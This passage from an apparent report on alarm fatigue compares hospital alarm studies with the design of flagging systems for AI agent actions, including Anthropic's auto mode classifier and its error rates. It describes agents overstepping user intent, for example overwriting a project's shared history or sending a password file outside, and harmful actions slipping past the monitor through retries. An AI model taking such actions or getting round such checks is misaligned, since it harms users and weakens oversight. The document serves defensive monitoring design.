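None of these results shows whether nurses responded to a larger share of the remaining alarms. New wires and electrodes are still appealing because they prevent false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive. The equivalent for AI flags is to repair whatever keeps causing false flags, such as a broken log feed.

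A laboratory experiment measured how people respond to a higher threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, used a simulated chemical plant in which 30% of containers were faulty and students had no way to check an alarm. One group had a low-threshold alarm with 43% precision, and another had a stricter alarm with 69% precision. These figures imply that the stricter alarm missed about seven of the 30 faulty containers, while the other missed about one. Yet fewer faulty containers got past the students with the stricter alarm, because they acted on practically every alarm, while most students with the low-threshold alarm acted on only some.

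This is good evidence that a less sensitive detector can make the whole system safer. It doesn't show that raising precision from 1% to 7% would have a similar effect, since people may still ignore flags that are right only 7% of the time.

### Filtering flags with a second check

A company can also keep a sensitive detector and put a slower, more careful one behind it. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. A fast classifier, told to err on the side of blocking, makes a yes-or-no decision about each action. If it flags the action, the same model examines the same information again and reasons step by step. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

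| Test set | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary use | 8.5% wrongly flagged | 0.4% wrongly flagged |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second check removed about 95% of the wrong flags, but misses on the real cases rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is nine misses out of only 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, and Anthropic doesn't explain the figure. That misses rose is more certain than how much they rose, because they also roughly tripled on the much larger artificial set.

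In the worked example, both checks together left about 408 flags a day, 8.3 of them correct. The fast check alone would produce about 8,500, with 9.3 correct. To make up for losing about one correct flag a day, reviewers would have to respond to the remaining correct flags only about an eighth more often, which seems very likely when they have a twentieth as many flags to review. But Anthropic measured the classifier's errors, not whether people respond better to filtered flags.

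In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and Claude overwrites the project's shared history. A second check that uses only the same conversation will have difficulty correcting this mistake, but the user knows what they meant. In these cases, asking the user one specific question may be better than letting the second check dismiss the flag.

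### Warnings that state their likelihood

A yes-or-no alarm gives the same signal for a near-certain fault and a faint suspicion. A *likelihood alarm system* uses several thresholds, so that a red alarm means a fault is very likely and a yellow warning means it is only possible. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared such systems at the simulated plant with 44 students, who again couldn't check. Every version flagged the same 68 of 100 containers, about 29 of them faulty, but the graded versions sorted the 68 into groups:

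| System | Signals students acted on | Estimated share of flagged faults they acted on | Estimated needless actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 38 of 68 alarms | 56% | 22 |
| Two grades | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 60% | 11 |
| Three grades | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 70% | 9 |

The estimates in the last two columns assume that students couldn't tell true from false signals of the same colour. Wiczorek and colleagues found that grading significantly reduced needless actions but did not significantly reduce misses. With about 15 students in each group, they could easily have overlooked a real reduction in misses, but an earlier experiment in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) gives no sign of one. Students in that experiment answered about 70% of yes-or-no alarms. With two grades, they answered 99% of the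 red alarms and 31% of the yellow warnings, which works out at about 64% of the true signals.

Grading seems to move the cry-wolf effect into the lower grades. Students with three grades ignored nearly all the yellow warnings, about six of which were true. They were treating the system much like a yes-or-no alarm with a stricter threshold. Zirk and colleagues found that an actual yes-or-no alarm with that threshold led to fewer misses than either graded system.

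When people can check whether an alarm is correct, graded alarms mainly save them time. Wiczorek and Manzey gave some of their students a way to look up the true state of each container. Students with yes-or-no alarms checked 92% of them, while students with graded alarms checked 92% of the yellow warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and acted on the rest without checking. Both groups made about equally few errors, but the group with graded alarms got more of their other work done. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a similar result from a driving simulator, though those alerts were graded by how urgent a hazard was rather than how likely. People trusted the graded alerts more and made fewer inappropriate responses to unnecessary ones.

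The labels have to match the real odds, which can be low even in the top grade. If System A marked its 108 highest-scoring flags red, about one in 14 of them would be correct, compared with one in 900 of the rest. Reviewers would soon distrust a red label that said "harm very likely". A more honest label would say "about 1 in 14 of these needs action", with the figure updated from audits.

### Showing evidence and interrupting less

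In the plant experiments, a quick check nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect, so a flag should show the facts that a reviewer needs to judge it. This also saves time. System A's flags take about 84 hours a day to check at five minutes each, but 17 hours at one minute each, which is within the 40 hours that five reviewers have. A short extract could leave out the line that shows the harm, so the full log should be one click away.

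The agent's own explanation may be poor evidence. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on overstepping actions when it could also read the agent's messages and the output of its tools, so Anthropic shows the classifier only what the user asked for and what the agent tried to do. The test didn't involve human reviewers, but a fluent justification could mislead a tired reviewer too.

A flag doesn't have to interrupt anyone if it can wait. Clinicians confirmed 67% of the correct TREWS alerts without any pop-up. A simple rule is to interrupt only when the flag's deadline would pass before the reviewer next looks at the queue. If reviewers go through the queue every hour, a pop-up for a flag with a one-day deadline distracts them for no benefit. But if the system underestimates the urgency of a serious case, this rule will leave the case in the queue without a pop-up.

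### Merging duplicates and removing useless types

Merging repeated flags about one incident always reduces volume, but it can raise or lower precision. Suppose System A's 1,000 wrong flags come from 100 incidents, while its nine correct flags each describe a different incident. Merging leaves 109 flags, and precision rises from 0.9% to 8.3%. If instead the wrong flags each describe a different incident and the nine correct ones describe only three, merging leaves 1,003 flags and precision falls to 0.3%. The company should check which case applies before it promises reviewers higher precision.

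Merging can also hide an incident that is getting worse. For example, an agent might read a password file several times and then send it to an outside address. The last step should raise a new flag even if a reviewer has already dismissed the earlier ones, so merging should cover only events that add nothing new.

Removing a whole type of flag saves more time but is riskier, and a high override rate is a bad reason to do it. In the outpatient study by Nanji's group, most of the kidney alerts that clinicians overrode were correct. A hospital that deleted the types of alert with high override rates could have lost some of its most useful ones.

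An audit is a better guide. In the earlier example, a flag was worth checking if its precision was above 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that a type of flag is below that threshold, auditors need to check 598 randomly chosen flags of that type and find none correct. At five minutes each, that takes about 50 hours, which is less time than reviewers would need to check one day's flags from a rule that produces 800 a day. The company can keep the removed flags in a log and sample them occasionally, in case a change in the agents makes them useful again.

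### Training and local settings

*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured what intensive-care nurses did. Researchers watched 60 nurses at a hospital in southern Iran for 100 hours before and 100 hours after a course on alarms. The course had six four-hour sessions and taught nurses to prepare the patient's skin for electrodes, replace electrodes daily and adjust alarm limits.

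| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 694 | 522 |
| False alarms | 552 | 255 |
| True alarms, including technical faults | 142 | 267 |
| Effective responses | 270 (38.9%) | 245 (46.9%) |
| Average response time | 51.9 seconds | 30.8 seconds |

The share of effective responses rose, but their number fell, and a much larger share of the alarms were true. If nurses had responded effectively to about 60% of true alarms and 34% of false ones throughout, the overall rate would still have risen from 39% to 47%. The study doesn't report effective responses separately for true alarms, so the rate may have risen without any change in how nurses responded to either kind.

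The study also had no comparison unit without the course. True alarms nearly doubled, so the patients may have been sicker in the second period. The nurses could also have been trying harder because they knew what the observers wanted to see. The longest wait fell from 17.3 minutes to 1.6, which would matter a lot if the course caused it, but a single bad shift could have produced the earlier figure. Even after the course, a third of alarms got no response.

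Local policies often rely on staff to adjust the limits for each patient. After the course, only 14% of alarms came from monitors adjusted for the individual patient. Part of the reason may be that the monitors are hard to use. In *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021) asked 30 intensive-care nurses to carry out 40 common tasks on a monitor they used at work. There were only two tasks that all 30 nurses completed. Half failed to change the lower limit for average blood pressure, and half couldn't deal with a false heart-trace alarm. Sowan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which new default settings and standard training weren't enough to make the alarm system safer.

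Easier controls wouldn't solve the whole problem, because people may not know which setting is best. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) concludes that users often can't identify the best setting, partly because the information they need is hard to collect. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases doesn't know how many harmful actions a higher threshold would miss. So it seems better for reviewers to report noisy rules and for someone with audit data to set the threshold.

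### Blocking automatically

A company can let the detector block every action it flags instead of sending the flags to people. This always stops at least as many harmful actions, because reviewers who see only flagged actions can't stop any others. At auto mode's error rates, blocking would stop 8.3 of the ten daily harmful actions, compared with about one for the five reviewers in the worked example. Reviewers could improve on blocking only by releasing the 400 harmless actions it also stops.

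The case for blocking therefore depends on how much harm a wrong block does. In auto mode it does little, because Claude is told why the action was blocked and instructed to look for a safer approach without working around the block. Anthropic says Claude usually finds one. In a hospital, by contrast, software that automatically refused a drug order could kill a patient who needed the drug. Auto mode also suspends standing rules that let the agent run almost any code, so the classifier checks commands that would never have reached the user in manual mode.

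The main objection to blocking is that it moves the errors to the classifier. Nobody looks at the 17% of overstepping actions the classifier misses, whereas a careful user who had to approve each action might have caught them. A developer who wants fewer interruptions also has a reason to accept more misses, as Anthropic did when it added the second check. A blocked agent can also try again, and if each attempt at a harmful action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Auto mode hands control to the user after three blocks in a row, but an attempt may succeed before then.

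Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes, although the testers' results suggest that such review may not be careful. For a few irreversible actions, such as deleting a production database, the company can require both the classifier and a person to approve. The person's review can then only add protection, and because the prompts are rare, people have more time to read each one. The company can test whether people use that time well with seeded flags.

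### How quickly trust recovers

Better flags may not help right away, because reviewers remember the old ones. The students with the stricter alarm at the simulated plant had never used the looser one, so their high response rate doesn't show how quickly people come to trust an alarm after it improves.

Moving from System A to System B raises precision from 0.9% to 7.4%, but each reviewer sees slightly fewer correct flags, about 1.6 a day instead of 1.8. The only improvement is that fewer wrong flags appear, which is easy to overlook. A reviewer who judges the source by its last 1,000 flags would perceive a precision of only about 2.3% after ten working days, and would take about 46 working days to perceive 7.4%. People who give more weight to recent experience would adjust faster.

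Reviewers who dismiss flags unread may take far longer, because they don't find out which ones were correct. Someone who opens one flag in ten would find a correct one only about every six working days. In the experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, trust in the alarms changed during a 15-minute session only among students who could check them. The alarms' precision stayed the same throughout, so the experiment didn't measure recovery, but the result fits the idea that people revise their trust when they see whether alarms were right.

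A manager can speed this up by telling reviewers the new precision, showing them recent correct flags, and asking them to open every flag for the first few weeks. With System B, opening every flag would take each reviewer less than two hours a day. The manager could seed flags in the first week and again after two or three months to see whether the response is still rising or whether an early improvement came only from the system's novelty.
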